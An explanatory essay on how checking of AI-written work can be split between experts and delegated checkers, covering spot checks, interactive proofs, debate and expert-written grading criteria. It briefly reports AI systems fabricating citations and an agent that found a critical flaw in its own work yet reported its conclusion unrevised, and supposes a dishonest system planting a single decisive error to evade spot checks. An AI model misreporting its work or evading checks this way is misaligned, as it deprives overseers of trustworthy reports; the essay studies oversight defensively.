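# Which parts of checking AI output need experts and which can be delegated

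## What has to be checked in a piece of AI work

AI systems now write research reports, mathematical proofs, computer programs and summaries of medical evidence. Checking such work means finding out whether it is right and whether it is fit for its intended use. People who know a subject well enough to do this are scarce, and much of their checking is routine, such as opening links, redoing sums and running code. The job could therefore be divided, with programs, weaker AI models or people without training in the subject doing some of it and experts doing only what needs them. Whether a division works depends largely on which faults it leaves undetected.

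Take an invented example. A regional health service has to choose between two heart-failure drugs, A and B, and wants the one that will keep more patients out of hospital over the next several years. It asks an AI system for a memo. The memo has 40 citations, a dozen calculations, a short script that pools the trial results, and a recommendation to buy drug B. It reads well. It also contains four errors:

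- A table gives the number of patients in five trials and a total of 1,284. The five numbers add up to 1,234.
- Citation 23 stands behind the claim that B causes fewer dizzy spells than A. The trial exists, but its authors found no difference.
- A sixth trial, which favors A, is missing. Its authors referred to the drug by an old laboratory code, and the AI system's search did not pick it up.
- The memo ranks the drugs by how far each lowers a marker in the blood after twelve weeks. The health service asked about hospital stays over years.

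### Five questions to ask of the memo

One check is whether the work follows the rules of arithmetic, programming languages or units of measurement. The wrong total breaks a rule of arithmetic, and anybody with a spreadsheet can find it without knowing what heart failure is.

*Do the sources support it?* For citation 23, someone has to open the trial report and compare it with the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests to cited reports from 14 AI models: whether the link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether it backs the specific claim. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the sources backed only 39 to 77% of the claims. Newer models have since replaced these, so the percentages are dated. Citation 23 passes the first two tests, but that doesn't show that the trial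 report backs the claim. Some citations fail even the easier tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that commercial systems fabricated 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

Better models may not fix this. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) followed eight AI systems through 100 research tasks and found that invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest systems, but unsupported claims appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight. In most cases, the system's own working files contained evidence that would have refuted the claim, but nothing had required checking the claim against those files before the report went out.

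*Does each step follow?* The memo passes this check. B comes out ahead on the trials and blood marker the memo uses, so the recommendation follows, but sound reasoning can lead to the wrong drug if its inputs are faulty. The memo would have failed if it had drawn a conclusion about all patients from trials that enrolled only people under 65. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports a more obvious failure, in which the agent diagnosed a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unrevised. This happened in 82.5% of the analyses.

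*Is anything missing?* A checker could confirm all 40 citations and still not notice that the sixth trial is missing. Finding it takes someone who already knows of it, or a new search that differs from the first. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews done with AI, warns that searches can miss relevant studies with unusual terminology, as happened here. It asks reviewers to test each search against a set of studies they already know and to follow citations from paper to paper.

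Omissions can be common in AI-written medical notes, but the number found depends on who checks. *One note in three* (2026) reports that omissions made up 54 to 86% of the errors found in published audits of notes that AI "scribes" wrote from consultations, but only 23.1% in its own audit. It attributes the lower figure to its reviewing panel, which confirmed 6.1% of suspected omissions compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. LLM judges are also unreliable at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes five types of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking more votes, none of which made the judges usable for spotting omissions in a single note. In an earlier study of AI-drafted patient messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as outright errors, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of each.

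*Does the work suit its purpose?* Drug B may well lower the marker further, so everything the memo claims about the marker could be true. The fault is in using those claims to make the decision. A careful reader with no medical training could notice part of this problem, since the request mentions hospital stays and the memo does not. A cardiologist would have to judge whether the marker is a good enough stand-in for hospital stays.

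Errors can also be sorted by the stage at which the system went wrong. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 AI research reports into 14 kinds, grouped as reasoning, retrieval and generation failures. More than 39% arose in generation, often as unsupported material that looked professional, and more than 32% in retrieval. Developers need to know the stage, but a checker, who has only the finished memo, needs to know where to look for errors.

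### Mechanical checks and judgment checks

In a *mechanical check*, such as adding up the patients, any careful person or program following the same fixed instructions gets the same result. A *judgment check*, such as deciding whether a blood marker can stand in for hospital stays, depends on knowledge of the field that the instructions do not contain.

Logicians have used "mechanical" in a related sense since the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for a mechanical method: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it gives the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a person could do it with paper and pencil; and it demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from that person. The entry describes this definition as informal because it does not explain the condition about insight. In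 1936, Alan Turing replaced it with an exact definition, under which a method is mechanical if a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can carry it out.

How to divide up the work depends on whether the checker's instructions contain everything needed or the checker has to supply some of it. Turing's standard for what counts as mechanical is too broad to help much here, because an AI model is a program, so its every opinion about a blood marker would count as mechanical.

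Whether a program can check AI output is a matter of degree. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) represents the extent to which it can as a number between 0 and 1, and points out that even at 1 somebody still has to specify what a correct output would be. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) ranks ways of checking the work of AI programming agents on a ladder with five rungs. From top to bottom, they are a test with a fixed answer, a rule that a program applies to the text, slower evidence from real use, a second AI model scoring against a list of criteria, and a person's approval. Macedo classified fifty published routines for such agents by hand and found that 70% relied mainly on the top two rungs. He warns against treating a model's opinion as though it were a test with a fixed answer.

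Checking the memo's citations alone takes different levels of expertise. A program can check whether a link opens. A clerk can check whether the paper is about drug B and whether a number in the memo matches the one in the paper's table. Someone who understands statistics has to judge whether "no significant difference" in a small trial justifies "equally safe".

Better instructions make checks more mechanical. If an expert writes, "Find the row for dizziness in the results table, and reject the claim unless the paper reports a statistically significant difference in favor of B," a clerk can catch the error behind citation 23. Tools can also make checks more mechanical. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, so once someone has translated a proof into Lean, checking that each step follows is mechanical. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*,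 OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of a large release of new results, included Lean versions of many of the proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean versions for 42% of the results. They added that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That comparison requires a mathematician's judgment, so translating a proof into Lean replaces one check that needs judgment with a smaller one.

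AI models can also take over checks that require judgment, but this does not make those checks mechanical. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews of journal articles better than well-paid experts' reviews on every measure they could construct. Such a review still draws on knowledge that no instruction sheet contains, and two runs of the model may disagree. Much confusion about delegation comes from treating whether a program can do a check and whether the check is mechanical as the same question.

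### Experts, delegated checkers and their mistakes

An *expert* here is someone who could have done the work under review, or who could say without help what is wrong with it. Expertise depends on the work, so a cardiologist is an expert on the memo's blood marker but possibly not on its script. A *delegated checker* is a non-expert, a weaker AI model or a program that does part of the checking in an expert's place.

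Any checker can go wrong in two ways. A *missed error* is a real fault that the checker lets through, such as citation 23 when the checker tests only the links. A *false alarm* is anything sound that the checker rejects, such as a correct citation that a clerk strikes out because the paper uses the drug's brand name.

A single figure for accuracy hides the difference. If one AI-written proof in twenty is sound, a checker that rejects all of them is right 95% of the time and worthless. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore keep the two mistakes apart, and work out how many candidates an expert must read for each sound one that gets through:

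1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

Here p is the share of candidates that are sound, r the share of faulty candidates that the check rejects, and f the share of sound candidates that it rejects by mistake. If one proof in twenty is sound and there is no screening, the expert reads 20 proofs for each sound one. A check that rejects 80% of the faulty proofs and 5% of the sound ones reduces this to 5. Four of those five are faulty proofs that the expert still has to catch, and nobody notices the sound proofs that the check rejected.

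### Why the question has become pressing

The simplest reason is volume. The OpenAI release consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution" and argue that mathematicians, whose attention is finite, will not be able to keep up with separating signal from noise. The point about attention does not depend on their view of the results. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model, Claude, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that the formal proof fills 17 million lines of Lean. Reading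 it at one line a second, without stopping, would take 197 days.

Ordinary science is under the same pressure. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI, a leading AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about double the year before. The organizers tripled the program committee to 28,000 people, which journals may find harder to do. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, describes a journal that turned a paper away unread because its reviewing capacity had not kept up with submissions. Some authors have started delegating checks on their own initiative. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

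More reviewers would not solve everything, because AI also lets people produce work on subjects they do not know. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) reports that participants in programming contests said they could not reliably judge whether AI output was correct in fields they did not fully understand. The memo's reader is in a similar position, and so, to a lesser extent, is any single expert, since the memo draws on cardiology, statistics, programming and the workings of a health service. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, compares checking AI work to airport screening: inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones, and someone checking AI work does not know whether there is an error, what form it might take, or when to stop looking.

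AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. Such a system could make honest mistakes, like those in the memo, but it could also mislead people without their noticing.

There are four main views on how to divide the checking. The first is that the check should be broken into parts small enough for a non-expert or a weaker model to settle. The second is that experts should write down in advance what good work must contain, and others should apply those criteria. The third is that machines should check everything first, and people should see only the doubtful cases. The fourth is that delegated checkers should do the mechanical checks, and experts should handle the parts that need judgment.

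## The case for breaking a check into small parts

The clerk can catch the error behind citation 23 without being able to assess the whole heart-failure memo. *Decomposition* means splitting a piece of work, or the question of whether it is right, into parts and checking them separately. Its advocates hope it will work for much more than citations and sums, including work too large for any single expert to check.

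### From amplification to factored cognition

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, started from a problem in training AI. People train AI systems partly by judging what they do, but some work is too big for one person to judge. Somebody comparing two designs for a city's transit system would have to weigh construction costs, delays, ridership and much else, and waiting ten years to see which design works better is too slow. Their method, *iterated amplification*, gives the judge help from copies of the AI system in training:

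1. A person takes a question, such as which transit design is better, and breaks it into subquestions. Which costs less? Which serves more people? What could go wrong with each?
2. Copies of the AI system answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The AI system trains on the result, so that it learns to give that answer directly.
5. The person starts again, with better helpers.

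At first the helpers answer at random and the person does all the work. The system then learns to answer questions simple enough for the person to answer alone, then questions that must be split once, and so on. If this keeps working, the final system approximates a huge team of copies of the person, none of whom had to understand the whole problem.

Breaking a check into small parts depends on whether a person coordinating several copies of the system does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that even a small improvement is enough, because the next round builds on it, and that human organizations often outperform individuals. They tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program splitting the questions in place of a person. The system learned almost as fast as one that trained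 on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved puzzles. So the method can work when a good way of splitting the problem exists, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can find one for real work.

Ought, a research nonprofit, tried the idea on people. Ought uses the name *factored cognition* for solving problems through small contributions from people who see only a fragment and don't know the big picture. Its *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a hard question, with 100 equally capable assistants who work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each assistant could have 100 assistants too, making 10,000 people in the second layer.

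Breaking work into small parts turned out to be slow in Ought's experiments. Reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. In its early sessions, Ought mostly gave participants 90 seconds per fragment, but it came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

In 2019 Ought stopped splitting up tasks and began splitting up the evaluation of finished answers, which is the version of the idea that matters for checking AI work. One reason was that checking is often easier than doing, as with a Sudoku. Another was that if an AI system or an expert can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce that ability by combining small tasks. Evaluation was still laborious, and 22 people worked on one question for over two months without reaching a verdict.

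### Checking more than the checker could do

Checking would take less work if the checker could inspect a few parts and safely skip the rest. Theoretical computer scientists have shown that this is possible for a wide class of problems. Their basic tool is the *interactive proof*, in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a limited *verifier* that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, usually partly random ones, and then accepts or rejects the statement. A good protocol is *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can get a true statement accepted, and *sound*, meaning that the verifier will probably reject a false statement whatever the prover does.

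*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses an example that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose an AI system multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, and reports that the product is C. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, recomputing C by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead flip 1,000 coins, write the results as a column *t* of zeros and ones, and compare A(B*t*) with C*t*, which takes three million multiplications.

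If C is right, the two results always match. If any entry of C is wrong, they differ at least half the time. Turning over the coin for the wrong entry's column changes the gap between the two results in that entry's row, so the gap cannot be zero for both heads and tails. Ten rounds with fresh coins therefore give a wrong answer less than one chance in a thousand of getting through. If the verifier recomputed random entries of C instead, and only one were wrong, it would have to recompute 950,000 of the million to have a 95% chance of finding it. Freivalds' check does better because each comparison combines many entries.

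Later results go much further. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, recall a theorem that applies to problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomical amount of time. It shows that a verifier with a reasonable amount of time can check the answers, given a powerful enough prover. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, developed a version that makes realistic demands on the prover. A server runs a computation and proves the result to a client, whose own work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, compare the verifier to a lawyer whose questions gradually limit what lying witnesses can say next, until they contradict themselves.

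### Proofs that a reader can check by spot check

Spot checks work poorly on an ordinary mathematical proof, because one false line invalidates the whole proof and a reader who checks a random page will probably miss it. The remedy is for the author to write the proof in a different form.

In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora explains the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") with an imaginary proof of the Riemann hypothesis, several thousand pages long. The proof's author can rewrite it so that a reader needs to check only 300 randomly chosen bits (zeros and ones). A correct proof always passes, while an incorrect one has a negligible 2⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of passing. The number of bits to read does not grow with the length of the proof. A computer can do the rewriting, and the new version is not much longer than the original.

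Arora compares the trick of making one mistake show up almost everywhere to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that it survives a noisy channel. For example, a message of two numbers can be encoded by plotting them as the heights of two points, drawing the straight line through them, and writing down the line's height at a thousand places. Changing one of the original numbers tilts the line, which changes all the heights except one. Longer messages need curves instead of lines, and the reader needs extra random tests to confirm that the author wrote down a curve and that it encodes a valid proof. Sudan (2009) writes in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that random checks can reveal errors provided that one chooses the format carefully.

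There are two obstacles to using this on a drug memo. The practical one is the amount of computation it takes. According to Walfish and Blumberg, early versions of these proofs would have taken thousands of years to generate and check. Later projects greatly reduced the computation, sometimes by a factor of a trillion.

The more serious obstacle is that some questions require human judgment. The theorem applies to proofs in a formal language such as Lean, but a competent person has to judge whether a contract is fair or a blood marker is well chosen. Theorists represent that person as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can see. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about interactive proofs become false once a computation can consult an oracle.

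*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the intuition. When a result depends on many of the oracle's answers and would change if any one were different, the verifier has to check them all. Nobody can write the oracle down as equations, so there is no general way to spread a wrong answer across the whole proof, as the rewriting does.

They also show that a few questions are enough when a result is *robust*, meaning it stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments behind it are wrong. The AI system first commits cryptographically to all the judgments it relied on, so it can't change them later, and proves that its result follows from them. The verifier then asks a real person about a random few. If a result can tolerate 2% wrong judgments, errors can change it only when more than 2% are wrong. In that case, 100 random questions would all miss the errors at most 0.98¹⁰⁰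 of the time, or about 13%, whether the work involved a thousand judgments or a million.

Chen and colleagues think many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. They leave open which realistic tasks qualify. The drug memo doesn't look like one of them, because its recommendation depends heavily on a single judgment about the blood marker. Asking five cardiologists would make that judgment more reliable, but the recommendation would still depend heavily on it.

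### When the verifier is a person

Verifiers in this theory never misread a table or get tired. Zhang and colleagues put a fallible person in the role. Their running example is a conference organizer who receives a schedule from a large language model (LLM), along with the claim that it contains no conflicts. The review works as follows:

1. Before the conversation starts, the organizer writes a complete list of requirements. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or room must not overlap.
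2. The organizer draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries. Say the draw concerns Lee, who has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45.
3. The organizer compares the entries with the original records. Lee's sessions overlap, so the check fails and the organizer rejects the schedule.
4. If the check passes, the organizer adds to a running score of evidence and draws again.
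5. The organizer accepts when the score reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects if the allotted number of rounds runs out first.

If the list has J requirements, a schedule with any conflict fails each random check with probability at least 1/J. The model cannot lower this probability by arguing for its schedule, because it controls neither the list nor which requirement is drawn.

Three numbers describe a check. Let *q* be the highest probability with which a false claim passes when the reviewer does the check properly, so here *q* = 1 − 1/J. Let *c* be the lowest probability that the reviewer does it properly, and *a* the lowest probability that an honest model gives a usable answer. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes a real check with probability at most

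q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. A reviewer willing to accept a false claim 5% of the time stops when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

Under the first error bound, a false claim reaches the threshold at most 5% of the time, however the model adapts its answers. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and can only place bets that are fair or unfavorable. That gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter when they choose to stop.

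The second bound limits how often true claims are rejected. If the threshold takes *n* checks to reach, an honest model gets a true claim accepted with probability at least (*a* × *c*)ⁿ, assuming that *a* and *c* stay constant. With perfect answers and a reviewer who does 98% of checks properly, this minimum is about 82% for ten checks and 36% for fifty.

Each extra check thus makes a reviewer more likely to catch a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. The bound on false acceptances therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the bound on false rejections sets a maximum. In one of the paper's examples, each properly done check catches at least 80% of false claims, and the reviewer slowly tires. Any review of two to eleven checks then keeps false acceptances to at most 10% and false rejections to at most 20%.

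Sometimes no conversation length works. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who does 90% of checks properly, the organizer needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% threshold, and a true claim would have practically no guarantee of surviving that many. If only one question in five is drawn at random and the rest follow up on the conversation, the number rises to 1,663. Follow-up questions may be good, but the model's answers help steer them, so they provide no guaranteed evidence. In this case, going through all 100 requirements once would be more sensible.

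### When small checks beat one large check

Zhang and colleagues argue that small checks can be preferable, despite being weaker and more numerous, because a complete check can be too hard for the reviewer to carry out reliably. They compare two ways of checking a matrix product, this time with 20 rows and 20 columns, on the same total budget of effort. They call a review *certified* if the bounds guarantee that it accepts a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

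| Review | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the whole multiplication once | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' check | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Redoing the multiplication would show whether the product is right if the reviewer made no mistakes, but the example assumes they get it wrong about 6% of the time. Each small check catches a wrong product only half the time, but the reviewer does it properly about 99% of the time, and repeating the checks catches more wrong products. Five rounds work, but the margin is narrow, because four let too many wrong products through and six risk rejecting too many right ones.

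The advantage also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it meets both targets too. Greater expertise has a similar effect, because an expert can handle a more demanding check in one go. Decomposition is therefore most useful when the checker is not an expert, which favors delegation. But the reliability figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured whether people perform this way.

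The paper also reports simulations in which one AI model questioned another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers without revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. These results don't test the bounds, because the questioner chose its own challenges without a complete list to draw from. But they suggest that a conversation without such checks can be of very little use once the subject gets too hard for the questioner.

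### How many spot checks are enough

Most AI work will not come in a format that makes a single error show up in many places, so a delegated checker will usually sample ordinary items. Suppose a piece of work has to meet 200 requirements, and a clerk can reliably check any one of them.

If 20 of the 200 requirements are broken, each random draw has a 90% chance of landing on a sound one. The chance that 29 draws all miss is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%, so a clerk who makes 29 draws has about a 95% chance of finding a fault. A clerk who never draws the same requirement twice needs 27. Without repeats, the same assurance takes 51 inspections if ten requirements are broken, 90 if five are, 155 if two are and 190 if only one is.

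The more checks a review includes, the more likely a false alarm is to reject sound work. If the clerk wrongly fails a sound item 1% of the time, and one failure is enough to reject the work, entirely sound work passes 29 checks about 75% of the time (0.99²⁹) and 200 checks about 13% of the time.

The clerk could send each apparent fault to an expert instead of rejecting the work. Sound work with 200 requirements would then produce two false alarms on average, so the expert would read two items rather than 200. But the expert would not see faults that the clerk overlooks. A clerk who misses one broken item in ten will find a lone fault only 90% of the time, even after checking every item.

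If 23% of a long report's claims lack support, as in the best case in *Cited but Not Verified*, checking 12 claims at random gives a more than 95% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. A small sample can therefore show that a report is unreliable, but finding and fixing every unsupported claim would still mean checking them all. But if citation 23 is the only bad one among the memo's 40, the clerk has to check 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

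Spot checks therefore work when faults are common, or when the format spreads each one widely. Walfish and Blumberg note that audits of rented computers also rely on wrong outputs being fairly frequent. Sampling may work less well on careful AI systems, because the few errors they leave are harder to find. A dishonest system could deliberately make a single important error.

When a single fault is decisive, the checker needs a way to find it. If the items can be checked mechanically, a program can check all of them. For items that require judgment, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose debate, in which a rival AI system has an incentive to find the bad step, so a person needs to judge only that step. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires the two systems to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful.

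## The case for having experts write the standard and others apply it

A careful clerk who knows no medicine or statistics can catch the error behind citation 23 by following a one-sentence instruction from an expert who knows some of both. In the second view of how to divide the work, this is the general pattern. Experts write the *standard*, meaning whatever a checker compares the work with, and weaker models or non-experts apply it as often as needed. Medical journals already do something like this with their checklists of what a trial report must contain.

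Having experts write a standard for others to apply saves more money the more often the standard is used. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. It put the cost of grading one attempt by hand at $1,200, for 12 hours of an expert's time. An AI grader working from a list of criteria cost $66 per attempt, but each list took many tens of hours to write. If that means 50 hours at the same hourly rate, a list costs $5,000 and pays for itself on the fifth attempt. The project ran 646 attempts in all.

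The heart-failure memo is a harder case, because the health service needs it only once. An expert might spend as long writing a list for that memo alone as checking the memo itself. The expert's time would be better spent on a list that fits every memo comparing two drugs.

### From formal statements to scoring criteria

Standards differ in how much judgment they leave to the people who apply them. A formal statement, such as a theorem written in Lean, is the strictest kind because all the judgment goes into writing it. If the mathematician writes down the wrong theorem, a proof of it will still pass.

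A test suite is a collection of inputs to a program and the behavior each should produce. It is less strict than a formal statement because it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a program whose timestamps lose their time zone. The repair has to pass a test that the program currently fails, without failing any older test. In the example, the repair passes the new test but fails three older ones that relied on the previous format, and a computer can detect this without anybody reading the code. If the repair passed every test, somebody would still have to judge whether it fixed the problem or only satisfied the tests.

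An expert writes a reference answer to a question, and the checker decides whether a new answer matches it. A program can do this if the answer is a single number. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that simple rules could check 60.3% of the mathematics questions in its data, but only 45.4% of exam questions from a wide range of subjects. For the rest, the checker has to recognize when two different wordings mean the same thing.

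The loosest standard is a list of scoring criteria, which suits questions that have many good answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses such a list. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of its criteria. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score is the total points divided by the maximum available.

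Adding up points can hide a dangerous fault. An answer that earns all 35 available points but loses 8 for recommending the double dose still scores 27 out of 35, or 77%. The expert can prevent this by making some items compulsory.

The checker marks each criterion yes or no, but still has to understand the text, because an answer can meet a criterion through paraphrase or implication.

Some work can be checked against more than one kind of standard. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) compares two AI systems that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof relied on Lean to check its proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on a model trained to apply written criteria for a valid proof. It also checked whether the faults that model reported were real, a step Lean doesn't require.

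### Comparing an answer is easier than judging it

The best evidence for this view concerns reference answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had AI models grade answers to mathematics problems, with and without the correct answer in front of them. They measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

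| Grader | Sees the correct answer? | Agreement with true grades |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (1.7 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.97 |
| Large model (671 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.98 |
| Large model (671 billion parameters) | No | 0.72 |

A model about 400 times smaller did much better because it was given the answer and only had to check whether two expressions were equivalent. Without the answer, a grader has to work out whether the solution is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem. On two sets of harder questions from many subjects, recent models given the answer agreed with human graders about as well as those graders agreed with each other.

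*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports a similar result for older models. Models that got a question wrong could still grade answers to it accurately when given the reference answer. They also showed little tendency to favor their own answers, a common problem when models grade without a reference.

Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with an expert's. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, anybody can check the drawing by tracing the loop. Comparing it with an expert's drawing would be harder and would wrongly reject most good answers. Chandak and colleagues therefore limit the comparison method to questions specific enough to have one correct answer or a short list of them.

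Su and colleagues extended the idea to subjects such as medicine, chemistry and economics. Two large models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, graded answers against references written by experts. Their agreement with each other exceeded 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 on college exam questions, on a similar scale. This shows that the two models applied the references similarly, but not that an expert would agree with their grades.

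They then trained a model a tenth of the size on 160,000 of the larger Qwen model's verdicts. Other models trained on the small model's verdicts did about as well as those trained on the large model's, scoring 31.2% against 30.3% in one comparison on college questions. So a small model can apply the experts' answers well enough for its verdicts to be used in training, although this is only indirect evidence of its accuracy as a checker.

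### How automated graders compare with experts

Criteria lists need more interpretation than reference answers, so a grader's agreement with experts matters more. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* has 75,000 criteria that physicians curated for 2,500 cases, and one of its two graders is a small model that physicians supervised. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, names cost as the main limit on having experts write such lists.

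Once physicians have written the criteria, other people can use them to evaluate medical answers. The coders working with Agnoli and colleagues had no clinical expertise, but the group graded Google's AI-written search summaries on about 3,500 health questions by having GPT-4.1 apply 41,180 of the HealthBench criteria. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Written criteria help in checking completeness because they state what an answer should include, so the checker only has to look for it. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it.

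Checking the summaries' citations could not have replaced the physicians' criteria. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between a summary's accuracy and how well its cited pages supported its statements.

Two other evaluations help show how closely AI graders match experts. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three AI models with three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, on 4,052 items from the grading of research reports. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work in their own field, without a checklist and without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour. They also trained an AI grader to make the same comparisons.

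| Evaluation | What the experts did | Grader's agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with each other | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria | 0.707 | 0.681 | Agnoli and colleagues |
| PaperBench | Engineers drafted 8,316 criteria, and an author of each paper checked them | 0.83 | No figure: human grades served as the truth | Starace and colleagues |
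| FinResearchBench II | Analysts graded 4,052 items | 84.8% | 81.1% | *FinResearchBench II* |
| GDPval | Professionals compared whole pieces of work | 65.7% | 70.8% | Patwardhan and colleagues |

The HealthBench and PaperBench figures are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed errors and false alarms. Random guessing scores about 0.5. The other two rows give rates of agreement, so the rows can't all be compared with one another. For GDPval, a coin toss would score 50%, so the grader had about three quarters of the experts' advantage over chance. Three of the graders have an expert figure for comparison. Of these, only GDPval's grader agreed with experts less than they agreed with each other, and it was also the only one without written criteria. That fits the view that much of the expertise is in the standard, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. PaperBench's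 grader had very detailed criteria, and Starace and colleagues still consider it less accurate than an expert.

It may seem odd that a grader can agree with experts more than they agree with each other. Suppose that every item has a right verdict, that an expert finds it with probability *a* and the grader with probability *g*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

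agreement between two experts = a² + (1 − a)²

agreement between grader and expert = ga + (1 − g)(1 − a)

The analysts' 81.1% then implies that each analyst is right about 89% of the time, and the models' 84.8% implies about 94% for the models. The models could get this result by making fewer slips. But if analysts and models share a mistaken belief about finance, they will agree on the wrong verdict, and the calculation will count it as right. A model grader's mistakes may also do more damage than an analyst's, because the model can repeat the same mistake on every report.

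Agreement also tends to fall as the work gets better. In *Autorubric* (2026), two AI models graded three research systems on 931 criteria. Their agreement, again on a scale where 0 is chance, was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest, and only 0.31 on the strongest system's most important criteria. Patwardhan and colleagues also found the highest agreement on the least capable models, both between experts and between experts and the grader. Bad work fails in obvious ways, so a standard that sorts today's output reliably may need closer supervision as AI systems improve.

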